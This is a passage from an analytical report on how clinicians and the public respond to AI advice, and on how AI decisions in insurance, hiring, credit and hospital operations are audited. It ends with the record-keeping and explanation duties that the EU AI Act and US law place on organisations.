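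The written explanations barely changed the break-even accuracy. If they had helped people tell good advice from bad, they would have raised the gain without raising the loss, and the break-even accuracy would have fallen. Instead, they mostly made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. This isn't surprising, since GPT-4V's task was to explain the classifier's predictions. When the classifier labeled a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole as asymmetrical and irregular, in terms that sound like a dermatologist's.

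The losses are larger than the gains partly because about 70 in 100 answers were already right without help. Good advice could therefore correct only about 30, while bad advice could spoil up to 70.

#### Doctors with the same kinds of explanation

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming the skin disease in a picture, with no list of options and no information about the patient. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice was right in about four out of five cases, and it raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely lowered their accuracy, whichever type of explanation came with it.

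This result is weaker evidence that clinicians catch the AI's errors than Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article. The doctors would have been wrong in nearly nine cases out of ten without the AI, so bad advice could lower their accuracy very little. An experiment on diseases the doctors usually recognise would be a much better test of whether they resist wrong advice. The doctors also made poor use of right advice. Their first answer was correct only about a third of the time with an AI that was right about 80% of the time, though many listed the right disease among their top three.

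Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", meaning that they got cases right only when the AI did. This fits the idea that expertise protects people from wrong AI advice, but the label is crude. A doctor with an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two cases would get both wrong 78% of the time without looking at the AI, and would count as deferential if the AI was also wrong on both. The finding that deferential doctors had done worse unaided therefore follows partly from the definition.

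Written explanations improved the doctors' accuracy least (17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone), although the difference could be due to chance. They did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely, even when the AI was wrong. This matters because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

#### Specialists, and a case against written reasoning

Dermatologists diagnosed melanoma slightly more accurately when AI predictions came with explanations in their own vocabulary. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the prediction alone and 82.7% with an explanation added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. More experienced dermatologists benefited no more than others. The result is a modest counterexample to the claim that explanations never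 help, but an average over all cases can't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's mistakes.

Explanations change how clinicians feel more reliably than they improve diagnosis. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised trust and confidence. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system that shows risk over time, the main risk factors and a written recommendation. The 16 clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy was about the same. Senior clinicians used the display to challenge the system, while juniors used it to organise their own analysis. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but hospital staff surveyed about such a system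 would probably say it was working even if their accuracy had not improved.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, go further and argue that people should be discouraged from asking models for their reasons at all. They did not run an experiment. They reason that a written chain of thought resembles human deliberation, which makes the model seem like something that could deserve deference, and that computers' reputation for objectivity then makes it seem superior. They cite a study in paediatric care in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They also cite research on choosing antidepressants in which explanations seemed to make doctors more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

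Lack and colleagues add that even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't guarantee that the reader rejects a wrong answer. The experiments support that point, but they give weaker support for banning written explanations for doctors. In the skin study, the harm from written explanations was clear among people without medical training, while physicians became better calibrated and did not do measurably worse when the AI was wrong. The case for leaving persuasive prose out of a patient-facing app is strong.

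### In working clinics

Experiments have no patient in the room, but *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined real consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't doctors. From July to September 2024, they could press a button in the patient record to get advice from GPT-4o, and they did so in about 47% of consultations. A panel of Kenyan doctors then reviewed 1,469 of these cases, comparing the notes before and after the advice.

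The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases and contained invented or inaccurate statements in 3.4%. One of these came from reading "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". But the reviewers judged that 115 responses contained an actively harmful recommendation. That advice reached the final record in 67 cases, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

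The staff also ignored a lot of useful advice. They changed nothing in 62% of cases. The reviewers had found a safety concern in 547 of the original notes, and the advice led staff to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of them. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that staff followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

Inertia, rather than a preference for bad advice, could explain part of that difference. The researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who does nothing, even without reading the advice, counts as following harmful advice when the AI endorses the wrong treatment and as ignoring beneficial advice when the AI correctly advises against it.

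The recheck also found that many of the "major" harms were judgement calls, and one reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37. The study had no comparison group, and its reviewers worked only from the records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) address the reliance on records by using on-site physicians and laboratory tests in their evaluation at two Nigerian clinics.

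A later randomised trial at the Kenyan clinics provided the comparison group. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, it covered more than 9,600 patients and randomly assigned clinicians to a record system with or without the AI. ReachMD, a medical news site, reports that decisions and documentation improved, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it. The difference wasn't significant. If the two groups were about equal in size, the AI's effect could be anywhere from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more, and the true range is wider because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial suggests that the AI did no large harm, but it can't show whether better decisions prevented a few failures.

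### Do clinicians lose skills?

Automation bias affects decisions made with AI, but clinicians who get used to AI may also do worse without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

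The 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall can't be due to beginners. But the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomized, and critics pointed to other things that may have changed. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer polyps. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.

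Another figure from the same study slightly supports the critics. After the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in about 25% of procedures, also lower than the earlier unaided rate. If the software helps at all, something else must have reduced detection whether or not doctors used it. Loss of skill could be the cause, but workload or a change in patients would explain the drop just as well. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when no box appeared on the screen, which might be easier to reverse.

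A better study would test the same doctors without AI on the same recorded procedures, before and after a period of using it, and compare them with doctors who never used it. Until such a study exists, hospitals have a reason to keep some unassisted practice and monitor its results, but little basis for deciding how much to keep.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's may not make them more accurate. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned the order and found no difference in final accuracy among either physicians or the public. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference either. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of deferential physicians, by 19 percentage points among those who received written explanations, but that measure has the weakness described above. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed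 Patient* nonetheless presents the physicians' resistance to errors as depending on their thinking for themselves first.

The better argument for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice is that it leaves a record. An auditor who has the initial diagnosis, the advice and the final decision can count how often wrong advice displaced a right answer. Without the initial diagnosis, the auditor can't detect automation bias from the audit trail. Committing first also gives the clinician a plan to compare with the advice, which is her main chance of noticing an omission.

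Another remedy is to reverse the roles, so that the clinician decides and the AI checks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health rebuilt its system to run in the background and flag possible errors automatically. Over 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, so independent confirmation matters more than usual.

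If the AI alerts clinicians only when it disagrees with their plan, a false alarm changes nothing unless they act on it. A correct plan therefore stays in place by default, without anyone having to be more vigilant. This arrangement still misses any mistake that the clinician and the AI share, and it would fail if alarm fatigue led clinicians to ignore the alerts.

The evidence for showing a model's uncertainty is weaker than its popularity suggests. All the participants in the melanoma experiment could see how confident the model was, yet wrong predictions still lowered their performance by at least 14.6 points. With no comparison group that lacked this figure, the experiment doesn't show whether it helped. It can only help if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so a hospital should check this before displaying the figure.

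The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, and the staff in Kenya had an orientation that warned them about errors, but neither group reliably rejected bad advice. General warnings may be too vague to use at the bedside. A doctor who knows that a system misses fractures on portable X-rays can check those images for them, but none of these trials tested training on a system's specific weaknesses.

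People also tend to dislike remedies that make them think harder. Lack and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer AI tools that don't require more than a superficial review. If a hospital picks the design its staff like best, they may catch fewer errors than they would with another.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Many rules guard against wrong outputs by requiring a person to review them. Ben Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that they depend on people reliably spotting wrong outputs, which people mostly can't do. Reviewers follow bad advice, and they also override good advice, often making the result worse. Some policies ask for "meaningful" oversight, with explanations and the power to overrule, but Green found little evidence that these solve the problem.

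Green also objects that requiring human review makes it seem safe to use an algorithm that nobody has shown to be good enough. When the algorithm fails, the reviewer takes the blame, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and then show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the system went live.

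The clinical trials mostly support him. Specialists, trained users and people shown heat maps all followed wrong advice, even though they could have rejected it. But his claim is too strong if it means that human review achieves nothing. In Kenya, there were 115 harmful recommendations in 1,469 cases, or 78 per 1,000, and 46 per 1,000 reached the record, so staff stopped about four in ten. That is useful if the alternative is to act on every output automatically, but far from enough if the hospital has told its regulator that a clinician will catch the errors.

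Clinicians also have an advantage over many of the officials Green writes about, because they can examine the patient, order a test or wait a day. Experiments with a single picture don't allow this, so the trials may underestimate what doctors can do when they have time, though not necessarily what they do on a busy shift.

Clinicians' ability to catch wrong AI advice varies so much with the task, the clinician and the workflow that a hospital should measure it locally. It can do this safely by giving staff simulated cases, some with planted AI errors (including omissions), some with correct AI advice and some with no AI. If staff catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 50% and 70%, provided the cases are spread over many clinicians. The hospital can then multiply the share of errors staff miss by the AI's error rate to estimate how often wrong outputs will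 get through. It should also count how often staff reject correct advice, because a clinician who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

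## How are AI decisions in insurance, hiring, credit and hospital operations audited?

A hospital can plant errors in AI advice because it knows the right diagnosis for each test case. An insurer deciding when to stop paying for a nursing home, or an employer sorting job applications, rarely knows the right answer. Instead, insurance disputes are mostly about who made the decision, hiring audits compare outcomes across groups of applicants, and lenders must give each refused applicant a reason.

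### Insurance: the nH Predict lawsuit

In insurance, a patient who is refused payment for care can appeal to have the decision reviewed. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, software from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The software compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate how many days of care she should need after leaving hospital, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

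The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth says that only its medical directors make coverage decisions, and that staff use the tool to plan care, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case now depends on whether they did, so in principle the outcome does not depend on whether nH Predict is accurate.

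That focus also limits what the plaintiffs can see. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on what it designed the tool to do, whether it meant the tool to replace physicians, how its AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool. The lawsuit may therefore establish who decided without revealing the basis for the tool's estimates.

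Little is settled so far. The court cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes naviHealth made could also explain the increase. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If a court confirms this, it would be better evidence of the tool's influence than the denial rate, because it would explain why staff followed the estimate.

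#### The "90% error rate"

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that patients win about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Posts about the case often cite the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only denials that were appealed. In 100,000 denials, the alleged rates would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The share of all denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. Reversals alone can't narrow that range, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

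The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage so that nobody finishes the process, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). This allegation weakens the figure further because, if it is true, some reversals were legal tactics rather than fresh medical judgements.

The figures for all private Medicare plans are more informative because more people appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that these plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that plans reversed more than 80% of those appealed, or roughly one in ten of all denials.

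An auditor could do better by drawing 400 denials at random, appealed or not, and giving the files to independent clinicians who can't see the original decision. This would estimate the share of unjustified denials to within about five percentage points. To test whether the software influences decisions, the auditor could give medical directors files that are identical except for the software's estimate. If a file marked "14 days" leads to more denials than the same file marked "21 days", the estimate is influencing the directors.

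The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and for class certification, the stage at which a judge decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit. Cigna faces one over a different system that, according to the complaint, let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

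### Insurance: Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, the American government's insurance for older and disabled people, has rarely required prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began testing this requirement through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which covers six states and 13 kinds of service it considers prone to waste or fraud. One private company in each state reviews requests with the help of AI.

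The AI review that Medicare is testing is aimed at a real problem. Average spending per service on skin substitutes, which the test covers, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to an analysis cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

But HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that the companies earn a percentage of the savings from denied claims. Medicare can penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, though an appeal-based penalty is weak if few patients appeal. The rules also allow only a licensed clinician to recommend refusing payment. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* object that busy clinicians will defer to the software, and that doctors can't see how it assesses their requests because it is proprietary.

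The first independent results measure the volume of care. Neprash and Barnett compared the change in the six states with the change elsewhere, which removes nationwide trends. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the baseline and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Volume could have fallen because reviewers refused only the requests that should be refused, or because the paperwork led doctors to stop asking.

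Medicare's oversight has found problems, but the documented ones mostly concern service. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent requests for information or corrective plans to at least four of the six companies within three months. TechTarget lists the reasons as delays, technical failures and poor communication. Medicare later ordered Virtix Health, which covers Washington state, to submit a corrective plan because its reviews were late, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. Fixing these problems would not ensure that a company has good grounds for refusing care.

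For each refusal, an auditor of those grounds would need the request, the rule applied, the software's assessment, the clinician's reasons and the software version. The version matters because executives at some of the companies said they were still adding features in the spring, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. The auditor should also follow a sample of refused patients to see who later needed the treatment. The programme was still running in November 2026, although members of Congress had introduced resolutions to repeal it.

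### Hiring: New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. Its main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 of 200 applicants from one group (20%) and 90 of 300 from another (30%), the first group's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

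American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under the four-fifths rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer can publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool, since the city's guidance says nobody has to act on the result. Other laws may still apply. New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to cover practices that have a discriminatory effect, even without intent, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

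The ratio also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Selecting 4 of 20 applicants from one group and 9 of 30 from the other would give the same 0.67. If a tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large would arise by chance in about 1 in 80 audits with 500 applicants, but in more than 4 in 10 audits with 50.

For tools that score candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could look equal in the audit but get interviews at very different rates.

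An impact ratio doesn't show why a particular person was rejected. An applicant from the group with the 20% rate may have lacked a licence the job requires, while someone from the other group may have been rejected because the software misread her CV. To find the reason, an auditor would need the person's application, their score, the cut-off and the weight the employer gave the score. The auditor could then resubmit the application with one detail changed to see whether the result changes.

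#### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits and found that 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), found that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each report contains many ratios. Of the 386 ratios that *Null Compliance* found in 13 distinct reports, 4% were 0.8 or lower. If low ratios occurred independently at that rate, a report with 30 ratios would have about a 70% chance of including at least one low ratio.

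Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation leaves these people out. Suppose that in the example, 50 more people from the group with the 20% rate had applied without stating their group. That group's ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all (40 selected out of 250) and 1.2 if it selected them all. Using bounds like these, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the reported ratios. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

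Some audits reveal little about the employer that posts them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on results that include few or none of its own applicants. When there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results had no connection to how the tool treats people.

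#### Compliance and enforcement

For the 2024 study, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use a covered tool, and employers largely judge that for themselves. Two companies can use identical software, but only one that gives the software's score more weight than any other factor has to publish an audit. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

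The city found little more than the students did, although it has powers they lack. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. City staff reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether its intake system was working.

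The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more staff and money and, under a new commissioner, had made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still measure only selection rates.

### Credit: a reason for every refusal

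An American lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons if she asks, and many lenders include them in the refusal letter. Unlike a hiring audit, these reasons are about one person. Lenders usually state them as reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "too much debt" linked to the inputs of a credit model.

In a simple scoring system, a lender gives an applicant points for each fact about her. The lender then compares her points with other applicants' points and reports where she fell furthest short. In this invented example, the pass mark is 150.

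| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Current debts | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Age of accounts | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 150 | 165 |

She lost the most points on her repayment record (15) when compared with people who barely passed, but on her debts (20) when compared with all applicants. The official commentary on the federal credit rules allows either comparison, so two lenders using the same model could truthfully give her different main reasons.

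She may also take the main reason as advice. If she improved her repayment record to 65 points, her total would be 135 and the lender would still refuse her.

With a more complicated model, a lender can calculate Shapley values or similar attributions and turn the largest negative ones into reason codes. The ranking also depends on how the lender groups the inputs. If ten inputs about debt each lower the score by 3 points and one about late payments lowers it by 8, late payments come first when the lender ranks each input separately. If the lender adds up the inputs by topic instead, debt comes first at 30 points.

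An auditor can test the codes by taking a sample of refused applications, improving the factor named in each letter and rerunning the model. If the score hardly moves, the code was probably wrong, unless several inputs carry the same information. The record has to include the application data, the model version, the cut-off, the comparison group and the table that links inputs to phrases. Even an accurate code won't reveal discrimination, since the lender may treat debt more harshly for some groups than for others. To detect that, the auditor has to compare applicants from different groups who have similar finances.

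### Banks' independent validation of their models

Banks also examine the model itself. For 15 years the American standard was a supervisory letter called SR 11-7, under which models were generally supposed to be validated by people who had neither built nor used them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced the letter.

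The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Reviewers validate a model by assessing its conceptual soundness (its design, assumptions and choice of data), comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. Validation should normally take place before the bank first uses the model, and the same principles apply to models bought from vendors.

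Reviewers check a model's conceptual soundness by examining the basis of its decisions, at least for the model as a whole. Before any loan has failed, they could ask why the model treats a rising savings balance as a risk. Where a theoretical justification isn't practical, the guidance accepts interpretability measures or comparison with other models. This flexibility helps with opaque models, though interpretability measures have the same weaknesses as any other explanation.

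A bank cannot see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To check, it could approve a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. It would lose some money on these loans, but it would learn whether the cut-off was in the right place.

The replacement guidance is weaker than its list of principles suggests. The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow it won't lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as novel and rapidly evolving, so it covers a conventional credit score but not an LLM that summarises the applicant's file for a loan officer. The bank has to decide for itself how to control the LLM, even though a misleading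 summary could change the decision as much as a bad score.

### Hospital operations: decisions nobody sees

Hospitals can use predictions to assign beds, plan shifts and fill appointment slots. If the predictions are based on the wrong things, some patients wait longer or get less attention. These systems don't produce a diagnosis for a clinician to question, so nobody may notice that a decision was made about those patients.

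A clinic's scheduling software may double-book appointments to make up for patients who don't come. If two patients each have a 40% chance of missing their appointment, and these chances are independent, both will turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If each has a 10% chance, both will turn up 81% of the time. The software therefore double-books the patients most likely to miss their appointments. A patient from the first pair who does arrive has a 60% chance of having to share her slot, a risk that patients booked alone don't face.

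A model may correctly predict that a patient is likely to miss her appointment, perhaps because she depends on an unreliable bus. If the clinic responds by double-booking her slot, the patients who already find it hardest to come will wait the longest. The clinic could instead use the same prediction to offer her transport or a telephone appointment, and the model's AUROC would be identical. If long waits discourage patients from returning, double-booking will also cause some of the missed appointments that the model is later trained on.

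Bed and staffing models can go wrong in similar ways. Some patients may stay longer because no nursing home has a place for them, so a model trained on past stays would partly predict delays unrelated to illness. If the hospital gave scarce beds to patients it expected to leave soon, patients likely to need a nursing home would get lower priority. A ward with too few nurses may record fewer observations, which could lead a staffing model to underestimate its workload and assign it even fewer nurses.

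An audit of hospital bed assignments should review the whole allocation, because the people harmed are those who didn't get a bed. The record needs to include everyone waiting at the time, their scores, the beds available and any changes staff made, so a bed manager's log of who got each bed is not enough. With the full record, an auditor can rerun the allocation without a suspect input and see who would have received the bed. The auditor should also compare waiting times for equally ill patients, much as the researchers who studied the care-management algorithm compared illness among patients with the same score.

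### What these fields and clinical audit could borrow

| Practice | What it reviews | Does it examine the basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance appeal | One refusal | The medical grounds, but not necessarily the software's |
| Insurance lawsuit | Who decided, and under what promises | Only as far as the court orders disclosure |
| Local Law 144 audit | Selection rates of groups | No |
| Credit reason codes | One refusal | Partly, if the codes are faithful |
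| Bank model validation | The whole model | Yes, alongside its results |
| Replay of a hospital allocation | Everyone competing for a resource | Yes, for the inputs the auditor changes |
| Clinical audit | Outputs for patients with known diagnoses | Yes, if it includes altered inputs or tests for shortcuts |

Insurers could adopt blinded review from clinical audit and apply it to approvals as well as denials, so that the reviewers' standard is visible. Employers could adopt local validation by auditing the system on their own applicants, at the cut-off they actually use. This would answer the main objections to pooled data and median scores. Someone could also read a sample of rejected applications, as a radiologist reviews missed fractures, to look for mistakes that don't show up in selection rates.

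Hospitals could borrow from banks, which commonly keep an inventory of every model in use. An inventory would help a hospital find the scheduling and staffing tools that no clinical committee has looked at. Effective challenge would give a hospital's reviewer the authority to have a system changed, not just report on it. Hospitals could also adopt the duty to give reasons, starting with a short notice of the main factors when software passes a patient over for a care programme.

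## What does the law require organisations to record, explain and oversee?

An American lender must tell a refused applicant its main reasons, but a hospital that acts on an AI diagnosis usually has to tell the patient less. The European Union has one broad law, the AI Act, though most of its duties for medical systems don't start until 2028. In the United States, the duties come from device law, rules for health-record software, civil rights law and state insurance law. Most duties in both places concern the system or the procedure, so an organisation can often comply without anyone learning what a particular decision was based on.

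### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, pricing health insurance and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Annex I lists product laws. If one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product, an AI system that is that product, or a safety component of it, is also high-risk.

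Most diagnostic software is high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device. According to MDCG (2025), the group of national regulators that advises on EU device law, this applies to AI devices in risk classes IIa, IIb and III. Diagnostic software normally falls into one of those classes. A device that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house exemption is not high-risk by this route, even if it does the same job.

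The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Who owes it, and to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Developer, for deployers and regulators | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Supply usable instructions (Article 13) | Developer, to the deployer | Same dates |
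| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Developer, for the deployer's staff | Same dates |
| Assign overseers, monitor use and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployer, for affected people and regulators | Same dates |
| Explain an individual decision (Article 86) | Deployer, to the affected person; Annex III only | 2 August 2026 formally, but probably later in practice |
| Explain an automated decision (data-protection law) | Organisation controlling the data, to the person | Already applies |

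Older systems can remain exempt from these duties for much longer. If a developer put a model of device on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the model, not the individual unit, so a hospital could buy a new copy of an unchanged system in 2030 and the exemption would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

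The duties for medical devices may also change before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving device law to another part of Annex I. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, this would exempt AI devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later restored some of them. Health Action International objects in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that such devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful duties. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, describes putting the AI requirements into device law as a single, streamlined route to compliance.

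Negotiators rejected the move on 7 May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But the July regulation lets the Commission limit specific duties where device law already gives equal protection, and the Commission must set out those limits by August 2027. The limits can cover the developer's duties on logging, instructions and oversight, but not Articles 26 or 86. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee again backed removing duplicate requirements for AI devices, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee's position, which isn't law, would keep rules on documentation and human oversight for health institutions.

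### Keeping records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, monitor the system and notice substantial changes to it. The Act specifies minimum contents only for logs from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for logs from diagnostic systems. The biometric logs must include the input that led to a match and identify the people who checked it.

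A developer could therefore argue that a log of start times, error messages and software updates is enough. That log would help an engineer find out why the system crashed, but an auditor would need a full audit trail to reconstruct why the system gave a patient an 87% probability of cancer.

Deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text published by activeMind.legal. If the software runs on the developer's servers, the hospital may hold few of them. Developers must likewise keep the logs they control, so a hospital should settle in the contract who stores which logs and how quickly it can get a copy.

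An organisation can also have a retention policy without being able to retrieve its records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A regulator could test this by picking a patient at random and asking the hospital to produce the record of her case.

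The United States has no general federal requirement that hospitals log AI decisions. Ordinary medical-record rules apply, so a chart may contain the output a doctor copied into it but not the version of the AI system that produced it.

### Explaining a decision to the patient

The AI Act limits the right to an explanation in a way that excludes most AI diagnoses, though many accounts say the right covers them all. Ankolekar, for example, writes that deployers of high-risk systems must give the people affected clear and meaningful explanations, and that many medical systems will be high-risk. Both statements are close to the Act's text but omit this limit.

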